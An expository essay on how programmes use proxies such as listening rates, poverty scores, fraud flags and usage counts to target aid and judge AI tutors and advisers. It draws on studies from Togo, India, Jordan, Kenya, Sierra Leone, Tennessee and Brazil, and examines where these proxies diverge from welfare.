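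The case for CHAHAK is stronger for women who would otherwise lose the service. Kilkari automatically drops subscribers who hear less than a quarter of the messages for six weeks in a row, partly to avoid calling wrong numbers. More than half of those who enrolled in the state of Odisha in January 2022 were out of the programme within six months. Calling at a better time could keep women with limited phone access enrolled, and in simulations it cut the attempts needed per answered call from 4.9 to about 2.5. The designers planned to test the system in one state before expanding it.

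### How good a proxy is listening?

Listening is a sound measure of whether a message reached someone, and the trials show that well-chosen calls can increase it. Its value for health depends on the message. Some advice, such as where to get contraceptives, may be enough by itself, but a few recorded calls may not persuade a mother to give up a practice that her family thinks is good for the baby. A reward that gave more weight to messages with proven effects would track welfare more closely than one that counts every week of engagement equally. The Kilkari trial could help to set those weights, although its results may not apply in Mumbai.

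SAHELI's team deserves credit for testing its own proxy when rising listening figures already made the project look successful. It published an inconclusive first survey, improved the method and reported every question in the main comparison, including those that showed no benefit. These choices let readers see how uncertain the health results are.

No trial has yet tested whether SAHELI chooses the right mothers to call. The health trials compared calls chosen by the software with no calls, so they tested only whether calling mothers helps. ARMMAN could test SAHELI's choices by randomly assigning some health workers to follow the listening index and others to follow a list based on medical need, then comparing the health of all the mothers in each group. If the second group did better, medical need would be the better basis for choosing whom to call, and Sunita should have been called.

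## Poverty scores and fraud flags in benefit programmes

Cash and food programmes have to measure poverty before they can target it, just as a programme that called mothers in order of medical need would first have to measure need. Governments in rich countries can look up an applicant's income in tax records. Where most people farm or work informally, few incomes are recorded, so many governments estimate poverty with a proxy means test. *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) reports that more than fifty low- and middle-income countries, with a combined population of over a billion, use one.

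### How a proxy means test works

To build a poverty score, officials first survey roughly 5,000 to 20,000 households. Interviewers ask what each household eats and buys. In Togo these questions took about three hours per household and covered more than 200 items. Analysts add up the answers to get consumption per person. The interviewers also record 10 to 50 traits that are easier to check, such as the roof, the toilet and the number of children. A regression finds the formula that best predicts consumption (the label) from these traits. Officials then collect only the traits from everybody else, calculate each household's predicted consumption and pay the households below a cut-off.

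Analysts usually predict the logarithm of consumption, so each trait multiplies the prediction. Suppose the formula starts at $3.00 per person per day, a metal roof multiplies this by 1.2, a motorcycle by 1.3 and each child by 0.9. A family with a metal roof, no motorcycle and three children has a predicted consumption of:

3.00 × 1.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = $2.62

The family's predicted figure is $2.62, so if the cut-off is $2.50, it gets nothing. With a fourth child, the prediction would fall to $2.36 and the family would qualify. But if the father lost his job, the prediction would stay at $2.62, because his job is not on the form.

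Visible traits reveal only part of a household's poverty. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) found that, across nine African countries, an ordinary regression explained from 12% of the variation in Ethiopia to 50% in Burkina Faso. A machine-learning method explained slightly more in four of the countries and slightly less in the other five, so better software adds little when the traits don't contain the information.

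For a programme that covers 30% of households, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock found an average error rate of 37% with fresh data. In a district of 1,000 households with 300 poor ones and money for 300 grants, that would mean:

| | Gets a grant | Gets nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 189 | 111 | 300 |
| Not poor | 111 | 589 | 700 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The exclusion error is 111 of the 300 poor households, or 37%. The inclusion error is 111 of the 300 grants, also 37%. The two are equal here only because there are as many grants as poor households. An official could also report that the test classified 78% of households correctly, which sounds better but is mostly due to the 589 households that were never likely to qualify. A lottery would do much worse than the test, classifying 58% of households correctly and missing 210 of the 300 poor ones.

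### Phone records in Togo

When the pandemic reached Togo in 2020, the government had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, had not recorded wealth. In April the government launched an emergency cash programme called Novissi. People registered by phone, and those who qualified received about $10 every two weeks by mobile money. At first the programme paid informal workers around the capital, whom it identified by the occupation on their voter registration.

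When the programme later expanded to rural areas, the government wanted to reach the poorest people. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers helped. They used wealth estimates from satellite images to find the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. They then surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers in those cantons and trained a model to predict each person's poverty from their phone records. The programme had enough money for the poorest 29%.

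A phone survey is too short to measure consumption, so the label in this case was itself a proxy means test, which captured about 48% of the variation in consumption. Phone use predicted a poverty score, the score predicted consumption, and consumption was used as a proxy for welfare.

The table shows the share of the poorest 29% that each method would have missed. The rural figures use the proxy means test as the true measure of poverty. The nationwide figures come from a simulation that uses consumption data from an earlier household survey.

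| Method | Rural programme | Nationwide simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Up-to-date proxy means test | No data | 37% |

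The phone model was the best option available for the rural programme. Nationwide, giving all the money to agricultural workers would have done slightly better. A new proxy means test would have done much better, but Togo had no register to run one on. The original rule did worse than a lottery at finding the poorest, though the comparison is partly unfair because the government had designed the rule to reach people who lost work in the lockdown.

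GiveDirectly, the charity that worked with the government on the expansion, reports that the phone-based system led to payments to over 140,000 people within weeks. Speed matters in an emergency because even a more accurate list is of little use if it arrives a year late.

Poor people missed out because of low registration as well as the model. About 40% of voters in the eligible areas tried to register, and 72% of attempts succeeded, so only about 29% of voters registered, and the rest could not have been paid even with a perfect algorithm.

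Aiken, Bellue and colleagues also found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. But they checked only households with phone records, so the check could not detect women who never received a score. In rural Togo, 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men. People could register with a borrowed phone and their own SIM card, which would have helped some women.

### Scores go out of date

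Poverty scores become less accurate as they get older because households change. In Rwanda, at least one registered trait changed for 99.9% of households within four years. To measure the effect on targeting, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock used surveys that followed the same households in six countries for up to eleven years. They trained a proxy means test on one survey round and compared its selections with households' consumption in later rounds.

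Errors rose by about 1.7 percentage points a year. Governments typically update their tests every five to eight years. After six years, the district in the earlier example would miss about 142 of its 300 poor households, up from 111.

Old household data cause about three times as much of this decline as the old formula does. Revisiting every registered household to update the data costs around $31 million in the median country, while a new sample survey to update the formula costs about $1.3 million. A government that can afford only the sample survey will therefore fix the smaller problem. The researchers estimate that most programmes should still update both every one to three years, because misdirected benefits cost more than the updates.

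Phone models may go out of date faster. In Togo, when either the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, the share of payments that would reach the poor fell by 10 to 14%, which erased most of the phone model's advantage over choosing the poorest areas. A study in Haiti found that a phone model trained two years earlier predicted wealth 15 to 30% less well than a new one, partly because people had switched from ordinary calls to internet apps. A drop in someone's calls, which once suggested poverty, may now mean that they have bought a smartphone.

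After a sudden crisis, an old model can misestimate poverty across a whole country. The World Bank trained four types of model on one round of surveys and tested them on the next. In Uganda, poverty rose from 18.5% to 21.9% after the 2019/20 lockdowns, but models without fast-changing indicators predicted a fall. Indicators such as roofing and schooling stay the same when people lose their wages. In a simulation, adding one fast-changing indicator removed almost all of the error. These tests concerned national poverty rates, so they don't show how many families an updated score would help, but the same reasoning applies to the father who lost his job.

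It is also hard to predict which model will stay accurate. In a World Bank contest, entrants trained models on three old surveys and predicted poverty in three newer ones. They had to choose a final model before seeing how it performed on part of the new data, much as a ministry must choose a formula before it knows next year's poverty rate.

Most evaluations test a poverty score while it is new, so they don't measure how well it works as it ages. A research summary from the Paris School of Economics (2025) questions this practice and the assumption that a survey records a household's true poverty. A family that held a wedding in the week of the interview may look rich. If surveys misjudge households in this way, some of the errors these studies attribute to the score are errors in the survey data, and a new model trained on the same kind of survey would reproduce them.

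### When the label is wrong

In American health care, a widely used model accurately predicted the wrong thing. Hospitals used commercial software to choose patients for programmes offering extra care for complex needs. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

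The cost predictions were accurate for both groups. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so cost understated their need. The researchers calculated that correcting this disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The developers needed a different label, such as the number of active chronic conditions.

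Consumption measures poverty better than cost measures illness, but it may still be the wrong thing to predict for a particular programme. After a flood, the people who need help most may be those who have just lost their income, including some who were fairly well off before. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues suggest that a model using phone data could learn to predict whose consumption has fallen most. That would require surveys before and after the disaster, but it would suit an emergency programme better than a list of the long-term poor. Togo's government in effect moved from helping people who had lost income to helping the long-term poor when it stopped choosing workers by occupation and started choosing people by poverty.

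### When the label is right but the goal is different

Even with a perfect measure of poverty, paying the poorest people is a different aim from paying those who would gain most. Similarly, the student most likely to pass the exam was not the one who would benefit most from help.

Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, compared targeting the poorest households with targeting those that would gain most from aid. In rural Kenya, a charity had given about $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. Using data from 4,749 households, the researchers trained two models on 16 traits of the kind used in proxy means tests. One predicted consumption per person without the grant, and the other predicted how much the grant would raise the household's total consumption. They used these predictions to identify the poorest half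 of households and the half that would gain most.

Only 26% of the poorest half of households were also in the half that gained most, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Annual consumption rose by about $405 in the half that gained most and by $247 in the poorest half, in dollars adjusted for local prices.

So the choice depends on how much more a dollar is worth to a poorer person. The researchers used a standard welfare function in which a person who consumes y dollars a year has welfare of:

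W(y) = (1 − e^(−αy)) ÷ α

An extra dollar for that person is then worth e^(−αy). When α is zero, a dollar counts the same for everyone, and as α rises, it counts for relatively more when it goes to a poorer person. The table uses results from the published version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), to show which households a planner would choose if the budget covered half of them. The second column shows what each α means for two people who live on $400 and $700 a year.

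| α | Value of $1 to the poorer person, relative to the richer | Share of the poorest half chosen | Share of the half that gains most chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 1.3 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | 9.5 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | 90 | 96% | 29% |

Haushofer and colleagues conclude that targeting by poverty alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". They cite an estimate of α of about 0.001 from an experiment in Nairobi. But that experiment measured how people felt about gambling with their own money, which may differ from how a community wants to weigh a widow's meals against a shopkeeper's. Many people would accept a weight well above 1.3.

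A rough calculation also suggests that the choice between the two halves is closer than the conclusion implies. The households that gain most gain 1.64 times as much as the poorest, so targeting the poorest is better if a dollar gained by them is valued at more than about 1.64 times a dollar gained by the others, which is not an extreme preference. The stronger finding is that at moderate weights the best list mixes the two groups, and a ministry that uses only a poverty score cannot produce that list.

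The form of the welfare function matters too. Another common function depends on proportional differences in consumption. With that function, the planner chose only 64% of the poorest half, even at the strongest preference for the poor that the researchers tested.

Household size explains much of the difference in gains. The households that gained most averaged about six members, and the poorest averaged three. Every household received the same sum, so the total gain was larger where more people shared it, but the gain per person was roughly $67 in the larger households and $83 in the smaller ones. Adding up gains across people, as the researchers do, is reasonable when each grant costs the same. If grants were paid per person instead, a different group might rank first.

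Choosing recipients by how much they gain would also shift money away from people with few other options. A widow lived in 36% of the poorest households but only 12% of those that gained most. Haushofer and colleagues warn that such a rule could deepen existing inequalities and suggest that people who gain little from a single grant may need longer or different support.

The evidence on gains is weaker than the evidence on poverty. The poorest half and the half predicted to gain most clearly differed in how poor they were. For assets, the estimated difference in gains was $34 in favour of the households predicted to gain most, with a margin of error running from $123 in their favour to $58 in favour of the poorest. Predicting who will gain also requires data from a randomized trial, which most programmes don't have, whereas a poverty score requires only a survey.

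A target for the national poverty rate can also steer money away from the poorest people. Suppose the poverty line is $2.15 a day, and a government has $1.15 a day to spend. It could lift 23 people from $2.10 to the line, or one person from $1.00. A government that wants the lowest poverty rate will choose the 23 people, even though the other person is much poorer. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2025) shows that this problem remains when officials have to rely on visible traits. Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues recommend minimizing the poverty gap, the total amount by which people fall short of the line, because this directs more money to poorer households.

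In data from 23 countries, this fairer objective did not leave more people below the poverty line than aiming directly at the poverty rate. Policies that targeted the rate cost at least as much for the same reduction in it, because they required a harder statistical estimate.

### Savings and names removed

Benefit agencies also use software to detect fraud, and often report success as money saved or names removed. If a ration card is worth $10 a month, cancelling it saves $10 whether the holder was a fraud or a hungry family, so an exclusion error counts as a success.

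Even fairly accurate software can flag mostly honest households when fraud is rare. Suppose 2% of a million households are cheating, and the software catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 3% of honest households. It flags 18,000 cheating households and 29,400 honest ones, so 62% of the flags are wrong. If officials cancelled every flagged household's card, they would report 47,400 cases of fraud removed, including the 29,400 honest households.

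*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) reports a rare rigorous test of an anti-fraud measure, a randomized rollout of biometric checks in the Indian state of Jharkhand. The rollout covered about 15 million people entitled to subsidized food. To collect their rations, people had to confirm their identity through Aadhaar, India's national identity system, normally by using a fingerprint on a machine in the ration shop.

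The checks did not reduce leakage, the gap between the food the government supplied and the food households received. A fingerprint shows who came to the shop, but a dealer can still hand over less grain than he records. The cost of collecting rations, including time and wasted trips, rose by about 17%. Most households received as much food as before, but those that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand lost about 10% of the value of their benefits.

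In 2017 the state began to use the machines' records to reduce deliveries to dealers who should still have had grain in stock. Leakage fell sharply, but so did the amount of food people received. Households bore between about a fifth and a third of the cut in supplies. The change happened everywhere at once, so this evidence comes from comparing periods before and after it and is weaker than the evidence from the randomized rollout. It suggests that the reform stopped some theft, but that an official who counted only the reduction in grain supplied would have overstated the benefit and missed the harm to households.

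The same researchers found that, between 2016 and 2018, Jharkhand also cancelled about 6% of ration cards in the districts they studied, and that nearly nine in ten of the cancelled cards had belonged to real households. The state had said it was removing invented names, though some of the real households may have been ineligible for other reasons. Such mistakes can do severe harm. Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet, in *‘AI for Social Good,’ is everywhere, but who is it good for?*, cite a press report of a man in India who starved after a technical problem with the identity card that entitled him to food.

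Telangana, another Indian state, used software called Samagra Vedika to search for ineligible households. The software links records from many government departments by predicting which ones belong to the same person. It can then flag a family that receives subsidized food but appears to own a car. Indian names have many spellings and many people share them, so these matches may be wrong.

Tapasya, Sambhav and Joshi (2024) investigated the system in *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana*, published by Al Jazeera. One widow lost her food card after the software confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. The state cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019, though the system was not responsible for all of them.

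In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck the cancellations. By that July, officials had reviewed 205,734 requests and found 15,471 of the households eligible, or 7.5%. This is not the software's error rate, because it leaves out families who never heard about the review, and some of the cancelled cards were probably duplicates or belonged to people who had died. Officials who saw the same faulty record may also have repeated its mistake. The review still shows that thousands of eligible families had lost their food, and that the state found them only after the court order.

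A fairer measure would subtract the harm of each wrongful cancellation from the savings. If a dollar of food is worth three times as much to a hungry family as a dollar saved is to the public budget, cancelling 100 cards worth $10 a month each does net harm when more than a third of the holders are entitled to them. Ministries rarely state such a weight, and a ministry that counts every dollar saved as a success in effect gives no weight to the food that entitled families lose.

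### The dispute over Jordan's formula

Jordan's main cash programme, Takaful, ranks poor families with a formula that the World Bank helped fund. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) reports that the formula used 57 indicators, including electricity use, water use, and car and business ownership. Families with a car less than five years old were ineligible, however little they earned.

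Human Rights Watch argued that these indicators often fail to reflect hardship. A family in a remote village may need an old car to fetch water but be unable to pay for fuel. A poor household may use a lot of electricity because its appliances are old and its home is badly insulated. Applicants also struggled to fit irregular earnings into the form. The organisation recommended that Jordan move towards benefits for everyone in broad groups, such as children and older people, instead of ranking the poor.

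The National Aid Fund, which runs Takaful, defended the formula as a sound way to identify the neediest families. It would not release the full list of indicators and their weights, which it described as internal and constantly changing. The World Bank defended targeting as a cost-effective use of limited money and compatible with gradually extending support to everyone.

Human Rights Watch relied largely on interviews, which can show that an indicator misjudges some families but not how often. A formula can misjudge a car owner and still be right about most people. But the public cannot check whether it is right about most people if the weights are secret. The agency has a reason to keep some secrecy, since applicants who know the formula can tailor their answers to it. It could still publish its error rates without revealing the weights, so that families would at least know how likely the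 formula was to be wrong.

### The case for scores

Defenders of scores compare them with what programmes would otherwise do. Without a formula, a local official may decide who is poor, and may favour relatives, supporters or people who pay. A formula treats households with the same traits alike, and an auditor can test it on thousands of cases. Older methods left room for improvement. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that a quarter of poverty-targeted programmes in low-income countries gave more to rich households than to poor ones.

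One study compared ways to identify the poorest households in southern Bangladesh, where a programme gave about $300 to each of 22,000 households and aimed to reach the poorest 21%. A proxy means test identified 52% of this group, a model based on phone data identified 32%, and villagers' own rankings identified 26%. A lottery would have identified 21%. However, *Targeting Social Transfer Programmes* reports that rankings by villagers were the most accurate of three methods in northern Kenya.

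The phone model does badly in this comparison, but it doesn't require visiting each household. Suppose a programme has to screen 100,000 households and gives grants of $100. Suppose also that a proxy means test costs $5 per household, a phone model costs 50 cents, and each finds poor households at the rate it did in Bangladesh.

| Total budget | Poor households reached with a proxy means test | Poor households reached with a phone model |
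|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2,600 | 3,040 |
| $2.5 million | 10,400 | 7,840 |

The proxy means test uses up half of a $1 million budget before anybody receives a grant, but with $2.5 million its accuracy is worth the cost. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues estimate that phone scoring would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes. The true figure may be lower, because the phone companies in Bangladesh supplied their data for free, and GiveDirectly, which ran the programme, expects future projects will need to offer them something in return.

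Targeting can also produce more welfare than splitting the same budget equally. In the Togo study, researchers simulated a $4 million programme for 154,238 people. An equal split would give each person about $26, while paying only the poorest 29% would give each recipient about $89. Every targeting method they tested produced more welfare than the equal split when it paid the right number of people. They assumed that an extra dollar is worth more to a poorer person, and did not count the resentment or distrust that people may feel when a neighbour gets money and they don't.

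Sahoo and colleagues estimate that targeting cash by visible traits could reduce extreme poverty to 1% in the 23 countries they studied for $170 billion a year. That is 19% of the cost of paying everyone an income equal to the poverty line. It is also 5.5 times what the same reduction in the poverty gap would cost if governments knew exactly how poor each household was. The estimate omits administrative costs, which the researchers expect to be small by comparison, and it assumes officials can collect accurate data on those traits from everyone.

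Most programmes use a simpler rule, one fixed payment for everybody below a cut-off, which would cost $243 billion, or 43% more. Much of the waste therefore comes from the cut-off. In the earlier example, the family with a predicted consumption of $2.62 received nothing and the family at $2.36 received a full grant, even though the formula was not accurate enough to show which was poorer. Payments that vary with the score would reduce the harm from such mistakes.

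The savings from targeting also depend on the poverty rate, and are large in countries where few people are poor. In Malawi and some of the other poorest countries, paying everyone would cost little more than the best targeted policy, and nobody would lose a grant because of an old survey or a metal roof.

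## Use and approval of AI tutors and advisers

Anyone with a phone or laptop can use a chat-based tutor or adviser, so its makers don't need a poverty score to choose who gets it. They still have to choose which version to release and judge whether it works. The makers rarely learn how a pupil did in an exam or what a trader earned, so they rely on what they can count.

| What makers can count | How it can rise without benefit |
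|---|---|
| Active users | A school makes the tool compulsory, or people return because the first answer didn't work |
| Messages sent | The explanations are confusing, or the tool asks needless questions |
| Ratings | People like getting an answer at once, and those who gave up leave no rating |
| Answers judged correct | The answer is right but the user can't act on it |

Suppose a farmer asks an AI assistant about caterpillars in her maize. The assistant's answer is to spray within two days, and an agronomist marks it as correct. If she can't afford the spray, the answer doesn't help her crop. Picking the caterpillars off by hand would work less well, but she could do it. The agronomist sees only the question and the answer, so he or she has no reason to prefer the cheaper method. Usage counts can also fall when a tool succeeds, because a farmer who has learned to deal with a pest stops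 asking about it.

Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't establish that an AI tutor helps pupils learn. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, a maths practice site with an AI tutor, among 6,000 pupils in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who did less. But the pupils who solved more problems may have been keener to begin with.

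### When a tutor supplies the answer

Bastani and colleagues (2025) showed that a popular tutor can reduce learning. Turkish high-school pupils practised maths with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version programmed to give hints but not answers, or with no AI. They then took a test without help. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* compares the results with those of pupils who had no AI.

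| Group | Correct answers in practice | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | No difference |

A company that judged its product by practice answers would have counted both versions as successes, though one did harm and the other did not improve test scores. Pupils' ratings might not have corrected the mistake. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, pupils with the ordinary chatbot copied its answers, including wrong ones, and misjudged how much they had learned.

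Unrestricted access to an AI tutor doesn't always harm learning. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, studied 334 university students preparing for an exam that rewarded good results. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use it throughout did better than those who first had to read on their own. The reward may have made these students want to understand the material, rather than just finish the work as pupils might with a practice sheet.

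Even help that comes after a pupil has tried a problem can look more effective in the short run than it does later. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, found that AI support after a mistake made the next attempt more likely to be correct, a result that a company can log within a minute. The gains on a later test were only marginally significant.

### Four trials in ordinary classes

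Four larger trials tested AI tools in normal teaching. Effects are in standard deviations.

| Place and tool | Groups compared | Use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, Gemini 2.5 Pro then 3.0 Pro, 2025 | 24 classes with the tool, 24 without | 69% of pupils reached 12 hours | +0.26 in maths |
| Tennessee, Khanmigo, 2024–26 | 28 school grades with, 25 without | Median pupil sent messages on a third of practice days | +0.06 a year in maths |
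| US university, GPT-4o assistant, 2025 | 15 instructors with, 15 without | About 15% of students ever used it | −0.29 in course grades |
| Brazil, Letrus, 2019 | 110 schools with, 68 without | 75–80% of pupils submitted each essay | +0.09 in exam essays |

The trials in the table differed in their pupils, teachers, tests and comparison groups as well as in how much pupils used the tutors, so more use may not explain the greater learning. Low use is the more informative result, because a tutor can't teach many people if few use it.

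### Gemini in Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the most favourable of the four trials, which Google DeepMind announced in June 2026. The trial enrolled 1,763 pupils in 12 junior secondary schools. For eight weeks, teachers built half of their maths lessons around a Gemini setting that guides pupils with questions. The teacher introduced the lesson, pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and the class then discussed their work. Teachers of the comparison classes had the same training but taught as usual.

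An outside firm designed the tests. The gain of 0.258 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile, though the margin of error means the gain could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Google and Fab AI equate this eight-week gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of progress, which implies that pupils in low- and middle-income countries typically gain only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations in a year.

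The trial tested Gemini together with devices, pair work and planned lessons, so it can't show how much the AI contributed. Google and Fab AI acknowledge this and say the teachers' work was as essential as the technology.

They also write that the high usage figures "carry just as much promise" as the test scores. That gives usage too much credit, because teachers decided when pupils used Gemini, so the hours mainly show that teachers followed the plan. The report's larger estimate, a gain of 0.38 for pupils who completed 12 hours, is roughly the average gain divided by the share of pupils who reached that threshold (69%). This calculation assumes that a pupil with 11 hours gained nothing, so the average for all pupils is a safer estimate.

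The conversations looked excellent in the logs, where about 97% of messages belonged to on-topic conversations and Gemini gave direct solutions in only 2% of its messages. But pupils who started with stronger maths skills benefited much more. The effect grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation of initial skill, so if the relationship is linear, a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 and one the same distance below gained about 0.06. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation, reading and digital skills held weaker pupils back. The averages in the logs don't show the difference in benefit, so anyone who wanted to help weaker pupils most would need their test results.

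### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Khan Academy, a non-profit with a maths practice website, launched its tutor Khanmigo in 2023 after getting early access to GPT-4. Khanmigo offers hints and questions instead of answers. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested the website and tutor together in daily remedial sessions at 18 middle schools. They randomly chose which grades in each school would use the two tools. The other grades continued with their usual sessions, which in most schools included other practice software.

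Pupils in the chosen grades practised for about 30 minutes a week, and the program raised their scores by around 0.06 standard deviations a year. The AI tutor may have contributed little to this gain, because studies of the same website without AI had found similar gains per hour of practice, and most pupils seldom used the tutor when they needed it.

A count of users would have missed this, because 96% of pupils in the second-year message records wrote to Khanmigo at least once. But the median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. The researchers also sorted the messages:

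- 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions
- 24% were clicks on suggested prompts
- 15% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning
- 13% were low-effort replies, such as "idk", or requests for the answer
- 9% were off-task, such as requests for jokes

A total message count weights a request for a joke the same as a question about perpendicular lines. Messages that contain only an answer are harder to judge, because a tutor that asks short questions will get short replies, and a pupil may have thought hard before typing one.

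In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat open automatically. This must have increased the number of open chat windows, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote. Over the second year, pupils still in the sessions increased their practice from 42 to 48 minutes a week, while their number of chats stayed at about 2.6.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder focuses on a larger estimate, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, which is the implied effect of a full year of participation. This estimate is too high if pupils kept some benefit after leaving the sessions, and it includes the effect of the website as well as the tutor. The program costs about $15 per pupil a year, so even a small gain may be good value.

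### A course assistant at a US university

The University of Maryland had an AI assistant tested in a trial before offering it to all of its 40,000 students. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) reports the results. Half of the 30 instructors in the trial added the assistant, based on GPT-4o, to their courses. Final grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower among students with access to it, and 0.37 lower in comparisons between sections of the same course. In those same comparisons, recorded participation in online coursework was 0.90 standard deviations lower. The estimated losses in grades were more than twice as large among students whose parents had not been to college.

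Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that these effects are implausible because so few students used the assistant. About 15% opened it, and about 40% of those had only one session. If it affected only its users, their grades would have to fall by about 1.9 standard deviations (0.29 ÷ 0.15) to produce the average drop. That would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%.

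Differences between instructors may explain more of the result than the assistant does. Instructors vary in how strictly they grade and how many quizzes and discussions they put online, and with only 15 instructors in each group, chance could have put more of the strict ones in one group. Access to the assistant might also have affected students who never used it, for example if instructors relied on it and gave less help themselves. Liu and colleagues found that users were more likely than non-users to report asking instructors fewer questions, but a difference among so few students can't account for the whole result.

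The trial is also weak evidence about tutoring. The assistant gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had it in tutoring mode at the end of term. Nearly three-quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on a student's own work.

A trial in which instructors designed their own AI tools had the opposite result. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.06 to 0.59. Most of its exams were supervised and on paper, so students couldn't use AI during them, which makes the scores better evidence of learning than course grades that include homework.

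### Essay feedback in Brazil

In 2019 Letrus used machine-learning methods older than those behind current chatbots to score practice essays for Brazil's national university entrance exam and select comments from a database. The trial compared this version with one in which paid graders marked the essays a few days later, and with schools that had neither. About 19,000 pupils in 178 schools took part.

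J-PAL's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil* compares two versions of an AI essay-marking programme, one using software alone and one that added human graders. Pupils preferred the version with graders, which raised the share who found the comments on their essays very useful by 6 percentage points, from 44%. The software alone did not raise that share. Both versions raised exam essay scores by about 0.09 standard deviations. The state of Espírito Santo waited for these results and bought the software-only version, which was cheaper. If it had chosen by pupils' ratings, it would have paid for graders who added nothing to the scores.

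The graders may also have eased teachers' workload, which is part of welfare too. With the graders, 9% of teachers felt their time was very insufficient, compared with 23% in schools without Letrus. However, Ferman, Lima and Riva (2020) warn in *Experimental Evidence on Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom* that differences in which teachers answered the survey could explain this result.

The largest gains were in proposing a policy for a social problem, a skill that software of this kind was poorly equipped to judge. Teachers probably made up for this, as pupils with either version of the software discussed about 35% more essays individually with their teachers. Ferman and colleagues found no significant effect on other subjects or on narrative writing, so pupils may have improved mainly at the exam essay, which still matters to those who want to go to university.

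The trial's results may not apply to schools with fewer resources. Vota (2026), in *Brazil Tested EduTech AI in Schools Before Buying. Will Gates?*, points out that officials picked schools that were ready for online technology. Of the schools in the trial, 93% had broadband, compared with 80% across the state, and only one was rural.

### Business advice in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran a five-month trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, some of whom could get advice from a GPT-4 assistant through WhatsApp. The average effect on revenue and profit was not distinguishable from zero. But with the assistant, owners whose businesses were already doing well did about 15% better, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. A follow-up article, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis, Clarke and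 colleagues, 2026), puts the loss for struggling owners at nearly 10%.

The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which suggestions they followed and how. According to the 2026 article, weaker owners followed generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgement to reject it. Cutting prices, for instance, may suit a shop with a healthy margin but ruin one that barely covers its costs. The company running such an assistant would need to know what happened to sales to find this harm, because the chats were much the same in both groups.

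Whether the assistant did good overall depends on welfare weights, meaning how much a dollar matters to each owner. Suppose a strong business earns $300 a month and a weak one $100. A 15% gain for the first is $45, and an 8% loss for the second is $8, so total income rises. The assistant would do more harm than good only if a dollar mattered more than 5.6 times as much to the weaker owner. This trade-off is avoidable if the assistant can be made safer for struggling owners or offered only to those likely to benefit.

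### Clinical errors and patients' health in Kenya

In medicine, the error rate is a closer proxy for welfare than messages or ratings, but it doesn't measure health directly. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported a study of about 40,000 visits. It tested an assistant based on GPT-4o that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

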